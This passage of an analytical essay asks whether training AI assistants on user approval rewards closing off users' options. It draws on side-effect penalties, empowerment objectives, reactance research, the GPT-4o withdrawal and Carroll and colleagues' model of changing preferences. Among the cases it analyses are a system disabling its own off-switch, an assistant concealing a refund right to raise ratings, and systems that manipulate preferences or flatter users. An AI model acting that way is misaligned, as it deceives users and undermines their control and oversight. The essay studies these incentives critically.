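where the sum covers all *N* possible situations. If there are ten situations and breaking the vase puts four of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. The designer multiplies this by a constant that sets how much caution is worth. With a suitable constant, saving a few seconds doesn't justify breaking a vase, but making an omelette does justify breaking eggs.

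The choice of *s′* needs care. Krakovna and colleagues tested several options in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry person. An agent that compared everything with the starting situation took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible. Comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step solved this problem, but it would not work everywhere. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, a driving agent would face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

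The formula also gives every situation equal weight. An agent would work as hard to ensure that a vase could still be stood upside down in the bath as to ensure that it could still be intact. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, but for an assistant, that would make the formula depend on approval again.

Attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of situations. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. The extra goals can be random. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a box into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, presumably because many goals become harder once the box is stuck.

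The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch and count its survival as an improvement. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty also gives the agent less reason to change things for the better. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, which removed every chance of pursuing the extra goals. The net reward was 1 − λ, where λ is the size of the penalty, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task.

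Reversibility-aware learning, which dates from 2021, tries to recognise irreversible steps directly. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes the agent as learning to predict whether a change from one situation to another is more likely than the reverse. If things often go from intact to broken and never back, breaking them is probably irreversible. But the method could mistake a step that people rarely undo for one they can't undo. Most travellers who book a refundable room never cancel, so an agent that learned from their behaviour might class the booking as permanent. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging reversibility over a fixed, short period and for applying the same threshold everywhere. It replaces the method with a running estimate of reversibility and a way to roll back bad steps.

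### Protecting the user's power to act

All three methods preserve what the *agent* can do. An assistant could score well on them even if the traveller's right to cancel lapsed, as long as the assistant could still book another room. More recent work tries to measure the user's options instead.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was in programs written by people, then trained the assistant on the longest stretch of code whose probability stayed above a set threshold. Routine code is easy to predict, so the stretch tends to end where the program could go several ways.

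In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. These results are encouraging for a small study, but the method measures how predictable a step is, and a predictable step can be irreversible. If most programmers delete the old database after copying it, an assistant like this might learn to write the deletion too.

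*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support users' agency in conversation. In one set of questions, a student asks for guidance but not the answer, and the assistant scores well if it gives only guidance. This protects the student's ability to work things out, which a right to undo choices would not do.

Heitzig and Potham go furthest, proposing a mathematical objective that would have an AI system increase human power in general. They define a person's power by how reliably that person could attain each of a wide range of goals. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power, so going from two goals to four adds one bit. The system doesn't need information about which goal the person has.

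A system with this objective has reason to ask for confirmation, because a person who gives a mistaken order loses the power to get what they wanted. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 1%. Their formula gives the person a score of 0.89 if the system obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers the score slightly, since it adds delay and another chance to press the wrong button. The system also limits how many options it offers, because people make worse choices when they have too many.

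The work is theoretical so far. Heitzig and Potham list some uncomfortable consequences. The system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently reduce what they could achieve. It might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them cooperate. A person who wants the system gone, or who wants the truth, has less authority under this objective even as their measured power rises. The objective also counts goals that nobody has. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could gradually give more weight to the goals people turn out to have, but it would then need a way to learn them.

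### Undo and confirmation in agents

An assistant that acts through other software can reverse only what that software allows. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four kinds. Reading a file changes nothing, and creating one is exactly reversible. Booking a ticket is "compensable", since the user can cancel for a fee. A settled payment is irreversible. If a user changes their mind halfway through a task, the paper's method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and resumes from just before it. In simulated tasks such as arranging travel, this gave results about as good as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But better planning can't unsend an email, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that the remaining losses will fall only if developers change the tools or leave irreversible steps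 until late in a task.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated the reversibility of 536 tools that agents can use, from reading files to posting messages. About 62% only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 received the most irreversible rating. These are draft ratings made with AI help, and when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, also with AI help, only 75 matched. In most of the disagreements, the review put the tool in a less reversible class. Rating tools is difficult partly because an exact undo requires a saved copy that the user can restore without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change.

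In one set of experiments, undoing an agent's edit by restoring a saved copy of the file also removed any work a colleague had added since. A more careful method that merged the two versions kept the colleague's work when it was in a separate paragraph and deferred the decision when the edits overlapped. The longer an agent's action stands, the more likely it is that other people have built on it, so an undo button may stay on the screen long after using it would damage their work.

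Rollback is also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, especially for outside effects such as payments and deletions. *POLAR* (2026) describes one system that has it, STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them if things get worse. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can return to an earlier state when it judges that its approach isn't working. This helps the agent finish the task but gives the user no new authority, because the agent decides when to go back.

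A more common safeguard is to ask the user before acting. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, lets an agent pause until a person approves its next step. Confirmation protects much of the user's autonomy, because the user makes the decision to close the option, but it preserves much less option value. A user who confirms the lease on the unseen flat knows no more than before, so the lease is still worth 2 and not 5.5. Confirmation lets users catch slips and misunderstandings, and undo also lets them act on what they could only find out later.

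Asking for approval also has a drawback, because a user who has to approve something in nearly every task may well stop reading what they approve. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and found that a gate based on their ratings would have paused for approval 1,904 times. That is about 1.6 times per run, slightly more often than under a simple rule requiring approval before every change. Only 119 of the runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt. Nobody answered these prompts, so the replay can't show how people would have reacted.

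## Whether people accept closures they did not choose

A traveller whose assistant lets the free-cancellation deadline pass has not made a choice, unlike the people in the experiments on finality. Research on choice is mixed on whether people accept outcomes in such cases. People did not come to like a holiday more when a computer picked it for them, but essay writers who were simply told what to write changed their opinions about as much as those who were told they could refuse.

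Psychologists have made two opposite predictions about how people respond when someone else closes off an option. Rationalization would raise their approval of the closure, and reactance would lower it. In a classic 1966 reactance experiment, Jack Brehm and colleagues found that people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift.

### Certain and merely likely restrictions

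Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suggest that both predictions are right, but under different conditions. Research on rationalization has mostly involved things people could no longer change. In research on reactance, people usually had a way round the restriction. For example, someone who couldn't have the record as a gift could still buy it in a shop. Laurin and her colleagues therefore predicted that people would rationalize a restriction that was certain and react against one that might not happen.

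In Study 1, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. The control group read nothing more. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. The rest read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the change would annoy them.

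Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower speed limits more favourably than the control group did (p = .04). Those who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably than the control group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). Both effects came from students who often drove in the city. Students who seldom drove showed neither, which makes sense if people rationalize or resist only what affects them.

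A student might also take the passing of a law as a sign that the law is good. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues ran Study 2 with 258 Americans, who read about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Some also read about a ban that was certain, very likely or somewhat likely. Half the participants read about India instead of the United States. A ban that was certain should seem equally well judged in either country, but only an American ban would affect the participants.

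In Study 2, people facing an American ban that was certain to take effect said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than did people who read about the same ban in India. When the American ban was uncertain, whether very likely or only somewhat likely, people said it mattered more to them than the India readers did. Without a ban, the country made no difference. But these answers measure how much people valued using a phone while driving, and someone can value that less and still dislike the ban.

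Some of the p-values in Study 2 are too small because the paper uses three degrees of freedom for comparisons between two groups, which have only one. With one, the certain ban differs from no ban at about p = .06 instead of the reported .02, and the very likely ban at about .10 instead of .04. The comparisons between the two countries remain significant, as does the difference between certain and uncertain bans. The reported statistics put this last difference at nearly a full standard deviation, which is probably an overestimate with only about 32 people per group. It is still the best-supported result in the paper, and the one that matters most for an assistant deciding whether to call something final.

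Laurin and colleagues acknowledge that some restrictions might be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalize, even when those restrictions are certain. Their example is a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on.

### Resistance that lasts or turns up elsewhere

*Turning Restriction Into Change* reports a related experiment that found little of either reaction. It compared a voluntary version of an environmental initiative with two mandatory versions, one absolute and one relative. Among about 110 participants, neither mandatory version significantly raised reactance. One came close to significance (p = .08), but the reported coefficients and averages are inconsistent about which one. The experiment did not replicate the speed-limit study's design, and it was too small to be more than weak evidence against that study.

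People can also go on resisting a ban after it takes effect. *Counterfinality* describes what happened when Dade County in Florida, which includes Miami, banned detergents containing phosphates in 1972. Residents bought huge quantities or smuggled them in from neighbouring counties, and they rated the banned detergents' cleaning power more highly than people in Tampa did. This fits the theory fairly well, because the ban was not absolute if people could evade it by driving to the next county. But people were not randomly assigned to the two cities, and those in Miami may have been judging phosphates against the substitutes they now had to use.

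Reactance to an imposed choice may also affect people's other decisions. In surveys and experiments in Germany and the United States, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, found that reactance to a COVID-19 vaccine mandate could reduce people's willingness to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures. A German survey, *How a generally well-accepted measles vaccine mandate may lead to inequities*, found that parents who reacted more strongly against the measles mandate were less likely to have had their child vaccinated against other diseases, though this is only a correlation. Similarly, a traveller might give the hotel a good rating but reject the assistant's next suggestion out of irritation, which a company that looked only at the hotel's rating would miss.

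### Opinion before and after a rule begins

Real rules allow a tougher test because people have to live with them. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies, one preregistered, that compared opinion in the days just before and after a change took effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* describes how the studies worked.

When San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles, people surveyed after the ban began found it less inconvenient, and less of a threat to their rights, than people surveyed the day before. In Ontario, Laurin surveyed 248 smokers twice around a ban on smoking in certain places. Those who answered the second survey before the ban reported smoking there as often as they had said the first time. Those who answered it after the ban began remembered smoking there less than they had originally reported.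 In the third study, 621 Americans became more favourable towards Donald Trump in the week after his inauguration in January 2017. According to the association's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this included people who had wanted another president or thought the inauguration had gone badly.

By December 2016 Americans already knew who their next president would be, so certainty alone can't easily explain why opinions changed in late January. Laurin attributes the change to "psychological realness", the sense that something is now an inescapable part of one's life. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group, because everyone got the same president on the same day. A week of ceremonies and news coverage might also have improved opinions.

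In *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) found that reactance was stronger before a policy began than afterwards. They found this both in surveys of 49,674 people and in six preregistered experiments with 4,629. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seat-belt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands, according to Neuroscience News' *Resistance to New Rules Fades Once They’re in Place*. In the experiments, people in Britain and Germany considered measures such as a vaccine mandate or a meat tax. Half read that the measure was about to begin, and half read that it had been in force for a year.

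This is hard to explain if only certainty matters, because a rule that is about to begin should then meet no more resistance than one that is a year old. Participants may have doubted that the planned rules would take effect, since governments do drop plans. Or a rule may need to be in force before people fully adjust to it. A fall in reactance may also mean only that people are less angry about a rule, not that they like it. In that case, an assistant that closed off an option would recover some of the approval it lost, but would not end up with more than it had before.

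### Three reasons opinion might improve

People's opinion of a change may improve because they learn that it is milder than they feared, because their attention shifts from what they lose to what everyone gains, or because they rationalize. Learning would make the new opinion more trustworthy, while rationalization would mean that the improvement is a finality effect. A shift of attention is harder to judge, because people may have exaggerated their losses before the change or may be overlooking them now.

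The table shows which explanations could account for each comparison.

| Comparison | Learning | Attention | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law certain or merely likely (Laurin and colleagues) | No, nobody lived under it | Unlikely, since both laws lay ahead | Yes |
| Days before or after a change (Laurin) | Possibly a little | Yes | Yes |
| Policy about to begin or a year old (Granulo and colleagues) | Only by inference | Yes | Yes |

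Laurin tried to rule out learning by asking people whether they had recently learned anything that changed their opinion of Trump. Attitudes improved whether or not they had. The smoking study is better evidence against learning, because people can't learn from a ban how often they smoked in a place before the ban began. But smokers may also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that the law now forbade.

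In the experiments by Granulo and colleagues, nobody lived under the policies, but participants could still infer that a meat tax that had lasted a year presumably hadn't been a disaster. The researchers favour the attention explanation, and found that people thought less about personal losses when a policy was already in force. Telling people about a policy's benefits beforehand also reduced resistance. But someone coming to accept a rule would naturally dwell on its benefits, so the shift of attention could just as well be a result of rationalization as an alternative explanation. And telling people about benefits gives them reasons to support the policy, as well as something else to think about.

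A better experiment would put everyone under the same rule for the same time and vary only whether it could still be repealed. Suppose a university closes a car park, and tells some randomly chosen staff that they have lost their space for good and others that it will review their case in a month. After two weeks, both groups know equally well what commuting by bus is like. If those who lost their space for good are happier, learning about the bus can't be the reason. Reminding a random half of each group about their lost space just before asking how happy they are would help test whether the difference depends on attention. If the happier group's advantage disappeared among those who were reminded, it probably depended on not thinking about the loss.

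### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model, for most users. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period. Users protested within hours, and many of them described GPT-4o as a friend or a working partner. Within a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

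The protest looks like reactance. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts tagged #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About half of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. But only 31 posts used such words, and complaining of being forced is already close to complaining about one's rights. Lai also notes that the posts came from only 381 accounts.

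OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If people accept what is certain, the protest should have been weaker this time. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that they peaked around the February retirement, then gradually declined.

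The peak doesn't refute the theory, because users had good reason to doubt that the retirement was final. OpenAI had already backed down once, and Laurin and colleagues suggest that people may likewise stop rationalizing their own regime once they see similar ones fall. Developers could also still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. The later decline doesn't confirm the theory either. Some users may have come to like the newer models, while others gave up, moved to another company's assistant or got tired of posting. Some never accepted the change. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that supporters were still campaigning in October, when OpenAI was about to switch off the oldest version available to developers.

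*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) describes a backlash and recovery on Reddit around GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI says it used the complaints about losing GPT-4o to improve GPT-5.1, so some of the recovery may have come from a better product.

Counts of protest posts leave out everyone who accepted the change quietly. To test the effect of finality, a study would need to follow the same users, including any who left, and ask them several times how much they liked the new model and how likely they thought the old one was to return. It would also need a comparison group. OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4o from randomly chosen users a few weeks before the rest, and truthfully told some of them that they could get it back later. If users who couldn't get it back came to like the new model more than users who could, that would be a finality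 effect. None of the published studies of the episode has this design.

### Hiding the way back

The groups in the 2012 experiments faced the same laws and differed only in what they had read, so any effects must have come from belief alone. Laurin and colleagues suggest that how absolute a restriction seems may matter much more than how absolute it is. An assistant could therefore raise a user's approval by hiding the fact that a choice can still be reversed.

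Suppose a traveller has a refundable room that is worth *b* to them, and the right to cancel accounts for *o* of that. If the assistant lets them believe that the booking is final, they won't cancel, so their benefit (leaving out contentment) falls to *b* − *o*. Their rating becomes *b* − *o* + *f*, where *f* is the finality effect. Concealment raises the average rating when

*f* > *o*.

If there is a 5% chance that the traveller will want to cancel, and cancelling would then save them 6 points, *o* is 0.3. With a finality effect of 0.8, hiding the right to cancel raises the average rating by half a point. Hiding it is also worse for the traveller than openly selling them a non-refundable booking, because they have paid the higher refundable price for a right they don't know they can use. The other 95% of travellers would not have used the right, so the harm would not show up in most ratings.

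An honest assistant may get even less approval when it is unclear whether a choice can be reversed. Many hotels will sometimes refund a non-refundable booking if a guest asks. A traveller who learns this from an assistant is in much the same position as the participants who read that a ban was only likely, and who became more attached to what they might lose. If travellers react the same way, they will approve more of "no refunds" than of "no refunds, but I could ask", although the second answer is more accurate and more useful.

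Concealment could backfire if the traveller found out, since the booking would no longer seem final and they would have good reason to stop trusting the assistant. Being open about the method might also spoil the effect. Laurin's research group says in the Magic Lab's *Rationalization* that people find it harder to rationalize when they can catch themselves doing it. An assistant that said "I'm calling this final because you'll like it more" would probably satisfy the traveller less than one that left the cancellation terms out of its summary.

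## Whether training on approval rewards closing off alternatives

With the numbers used so far, booking a non-refundable room and hiding a right to cancel can each raise a traveller's later rating by half a point. Whether training would push an assistant towards either depends on whose ratings count and how many steps ahead the training optimises for. Carroll and colleagues study the general problem with a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can change, including through an AI system's influence.

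### A person whose preferences can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some situation *s* and takes an action *a*, which leads to a new situation. A reward function scores each step. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a horizon of *H* steps.

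The reward function in a standard Markov decision process never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. An action can now change the person's state of mind *θ* as well as the situation, with probability

*P*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*).

A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. The model therefore also covers an assistant that makes a booking seem final when it isn't.

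With several reward functions, there may be no best policy. If one policy scores highest under the reward function of every state of mind the person could reach, it is the natural choice. If no policy does, Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous, because someone has to decide which reward functions matter before any policy can be called best.

Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his natural state whenever the system does nothing.

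| Bob's state of mind | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best by both natural Bob's scores and influenced Bob's scores. The system should never show him the content according to natural Bob's scores, even if he has become a believer, but should always show it according to influenced Bob's scores, even if he has stopped believing.

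Most people would side with natural Bob. But Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to Diana, who is scrolling on her couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants to keep getting them even when she is too tired to want them. Many people would side with the energetic Diana, so no formula that uses only the numbers can give the intuitive answer in both cases. Travellers who have lost the right to cancel might resemble either Bob or Diana. One who has stopped fretting about other hotels and another who has talked himself into liking a cramped room could both give a rating of 7.5.

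### Scoring by the initial, current or final self

A developer can add up the scores in several ways. The initial-self objective scores every step by the preferences the person started with. The current-self objective scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. The final-self objective scores every step, including the early ones, by the preferences the person ends up with. Over three steps, starting with natural Bob, the totals are:

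| Whose scores count | Do nothing three times | Show the content three times |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self | 30 | −300 |
| Current self | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final self | 30 | 300 |

The final-self objective is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight. But the total leaves out natural Bob's objection if he is no longer natural Bob at the end. Converting him scores higher even over a single step, 100 to 10. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence, since a system can do anything to people that they will later approve of.

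The current-self objective counts Bob's first objection, but later approval can outweigh it. Over two steps, converting Bob scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, but over three or more, converting him scores higher. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over many steps work roughly like this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

This objective can even favour an action that the person opposes in every state of mind. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in one state of mind scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, and in the other scores them at 25 and 20. In both states, the person prefers that the system do nothing. The highest total still comes from influencing the person at every step but the last, because someone in the second state gives higher scores to everything. Finality might have the same effect. If settled travellers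 give higher ratings to everything, an assistant could earn higher ratings by removing the right to cancel from people who would say, before and after, that they wanted to keep it.

Scoring by the initial self protects natural Bob, because the system gains nothing from changing his preferences if the new ones are never used for scoring. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him the content and to steer him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting the phrase "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place, to one person using one system.

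Relearning Bob's preferences every few months may not help, because he will still be a conspiracy theorist and will ask for more of the same. An assistant's users could get stuck in a similar way. If most of them have grown used to bookings they can't cancel, a company that surveys them before training its next model will record a preference for such bookings and treat it as the starting point.

The initial-self objective can also lead people to abandon the preferences it is meant to respect. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition gets him to write. He comes to hate writing, but the system keeps encouraging him because of an ambition he no longer has.

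### When closing an option pays

Suppose that a traveller rates an assistant once a week in the run-up to a trip. If the assistant leaves the booking refundable, each rating is 7. If it gives up the refund, the traveller is annoyed and gives a 4 that week, then settles down and gives a 7.5 every week after that. Over *H* weeks, closing off the alternative earns the higher total when

4 + 7.5 × (*H* − 1) = 7.5*H* − 3.5 > 7*H*,

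that is, when *H* is more than 7. At seven weeks both totals are 49, and at eight closing leads by 56.5 to 56. In general, if closing costs *c* points once and gains *g* points at each later step, it wins when *H* > 1 + *c*/*g*. With a gain of only 0.25 points, the horizon would have to be longer than 13 weeks. If the finality effect doesn't exceed the benefit lost, there is no gain at any step and closing never wins.

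To compare the other objectives, suppose that the traveller's initial self would give life without the refund a score of 6 for each week after the first, and that their final self, looking back, would give every week a 7.5, including the first.

| Whose ratings count | Leaving the option open | Closing it | When closing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial self | 7*H* | 6*H* − 2 | Never |
| Current self | 7*H* | 7.5*H* − 3.5 | After more than 7 weeks |
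| Final self | 7*H* | 7.5*H* | Always |

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about the current-self objective in a world without chance events. The person has two possible states of mind, and some action moves them from the first to the second, but nothing moves them back. If the highest possible long-run average score after the change exceeds the highest possible without it by any fixed margin, then every best policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because the loss from making the change occurs once, while the gain occurs at every step, so the total gain eventually outweighs the loss.

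The theorem is narrower than it sounds, because it applies only when nothing leads back to the original preferences. It doesn't cover Bob's case, since he recovers whenever the system does nothing, although converting him still increases total reward. A non-refundable booking may fall outside it too, because the theorem is about preferences, and a traveller's contentment can fade even though the refund is gone for good. If the finality effect wore off after six weeks at 7.5, ratings would drop to 6, and closing would never do better than the tie at seven weeks. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence increases total reward only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, because its rewards shrink at every step. How long the finality effect lasts therefore matters as much as its size, but Gilbert and Ebert's photography study followed people for only about eleven days.

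### Why short horizons do not remove the problem

In the weekly example, an assistant that planned no more than seven weeks ahead would have no reason to give up the refund. Carroll and colleagues agree that a short horizon can help. Some kinds of influence take more steps than a short-sighted system can plan, and others reduce reward at first and don't make up the loss within the horizon. But a short horizon can also keep a system from accounting for the later harms of influence. A recommender that looks one step ahead will serve clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes after the click. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Likewise, a short-sighted assistant might book the cheapest final fare because the price pleases the user today, without accounting for the user's complaint when their plans change in a month.

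The horizon is also measured in rated steps, not weeks. If the traveller gives only one rating, at checkout, the developer never receives the 4 that the traveller would have given while annoyed in the first week. The single rating makes the whole stay one step, in which the non-refundable room scores higher, by 7.5 to 7. A late rating can therefore reward closing an option even if the system never plans ahead.

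Some systems also optimize over a longer period than they seem to. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system chose only the next video, but the watch time it predicted depended on its later recommendations too. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps deploying such a system and retraining it on the results, each round amounts to one step of a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If its predictions are accurate enough, the system reaches the policy that is best over the whole session. Real predictions are less accurate and real users change, so nobody knows how close actual systems come to that policy.

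Developers of assistants are considering similar long-run measures. Meta's researchers, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, list a user's return the next day among the signals a company could train on. They chose the heart reaction as their signal partly because it correlated with retention. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. They also warn that retention itself is much harder to predict from a model's replies, so a company that tried to train on it directly might have little success.

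### What the argument needs

Carroll and colleagues define an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This definition includes influence that is a side effect. An assistant could come to favour non-refundable rooms just because its past bookings of them scored well, without understanding the finality effect or planning to exploit it.

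Training on approval can reward closing off alternatives only if the finality effect reaches the training signal. The person who lost the option must rate the outcome, or react to it in a way the company records, after the option has closed. A rating from a stranger who reads a transcript of the booking would not show the effect, because the stranger has nothing to come to terms with.

The system must also be able to affect whether a choice is final or seems final. Even an assistant that can't make payments has some of this power.

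Finally, the assistant has to discover the strategy during training. If it never books a non-refundable room, it can't learn that such rooms earn higher ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that assistants learned other ways of influencing users within a few rounds of training, in simulated conversations of one or two turns. A half-point difference in ratings may be a weaker signal than those strategies produced. If ratings of the same room typically vary by two points from one traveller to the next, it would take about 250 ratings of each room to detect the difference reliably. A company with millions of users could easily collect that many, though it would be a lot for one hotel.

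### Ratings given before anything has happened

Much RLHF doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because contractors compare replies before the replies have had any effect. On this view, the problem arises in a kind of training that companies mostly don't do.

Carroll and colleagues find that standard RLHF fits different objectives depending on whether a step is a word or a whole reply. If each word is a step, the contractor judges the whole reply after reading it, which resembles the final-self objective and might explain why flattery succeeds. If each reply is a step, training optimizes only one step ahead. Both comparisons are informal and rest on generous assumptions, and neither includes a finality effect in the contractor's judgement.

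Other ways of using ratings would bring training closer to what the argument describes. Training would resemble the current-self objective if users rated each reply as they went along and the system learned to maximize the total over a conversation, and the final-self objective if users rated the whole conversation at the end. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues did not know of the first method being in common use.

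Since then, companies have used users' reactions more directly in training. OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on users' clicks, then wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. The obvious response is to give more weight to what users think later, but that would also add more of the finality effect to the training signal.

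User approval can also shape an assistant without being used in training. Before launch, OpenAI tests promising models on a small number of users and compares the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A company that repeatedly launches whichever model does best on such tests is selecting for approval, even if it didn't train any of the candidates on approval. But this selection is much weaker than training when there are few candidates to choose from.

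*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that learns from users' conversations, including their comments on earlier answers and their long-term history. The experiments used a fixed collection of conversations, from which a model can learn only about choices that earlier assistants made. But the paper also proposes a loop in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own users. The model's behaviour could then shape the reactions it later learns from, as in the YouTube case.

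Longer tasks matter more than the volume of feedback, because users seldom react to a chat reply after anything has become final. As Cursor's coding model takes on longer jobs, programmers may more often react to an edit after other work depends on it. Coding agents are therefore closer to meeting all the conditions than AI travel agents, which can make final bookings but have not been publicly shown to be trained on how travellers feel months later. Even for coding agents, nobody has shown that programmers like an edit more once it is hard to undo.

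### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. One of the eight is their own proposal, which is meant to avoid choosing between a person's selves, the different states of mind the person could reach. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self would score it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. From these policies, they exclude any that could be improved for one self without becoming worse for another.

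The rule still allows some influence. In one of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, but every possible Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows an AI system to encourage either career, even though this closes off the other one for a while.

Agreement like that is rare, because each possible self has a veto. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy content, and tired Diana vetoes the nudges that her energetic self would thank the trainer for. In both cases, the system is allowed only to do nothing. The more ways a system could change someone, the more selves have a veto, and one unusual self can block an action that all the others want. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too cautious. They suggest that if no action passes, developers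 should ask whether to build the system at all.

Whether the rule stops an assistant from closing off options depends on what happens if the assistant does nothing. In the weekly example, the traveller already has a refundable booking, which stays refundable if the assistant does nothing. The initial self would score losing the refund option lower over any horizon, so the rule forbids the change. But if the traveller has no room yet, doing nothing means no trip. Both rooms are then better than nothing for every self, so the rule allows either. The initial self prefers the refundable room, but the later self may prefer the non-refundable one. In that case neither room is better for every self, and the rule doesn't choose between them. The rule therefore protects options people already have much better than options an assistant could have obtained for them.

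Another of the eight objectives scores each step by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing. This works well in the weekly example, because a traveller who had kept the refund would have gone on valuing it, so the contentment that comes from losing it would not add to the score. But a system following this objective would still push the reluctant poet to write, since he would have kept his ambition without the system. The objective also leaves out any improvement the system makes to a person's preferences, which is a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapist.

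### Limits on how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model but object that a rule that so often recommends inaction is of little use. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want. They would allow this influence, letting a system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within several limits, some of which directly concern finality.

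One limit is a budget for influence. Let *D*(*t*) be the distance at step *t* between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those expected under some baseline. The system must keep

Σ *D*(*t*) ≤ *B*,

and no single *D*(*t*) may exceed a smaller cap. If distance is measured in rating points, a finality effect of 1.5 would use up 1.5 points of the budget in every week after the closure. Closing first pays at eight weeks, by which time it has used 10.5 points, so any smaller budget would rule it out. The same budget would also stop a tutor from giving a student a lasting love of mathematics, unless the baseline already included a good human teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest a baseline of that kind for education.

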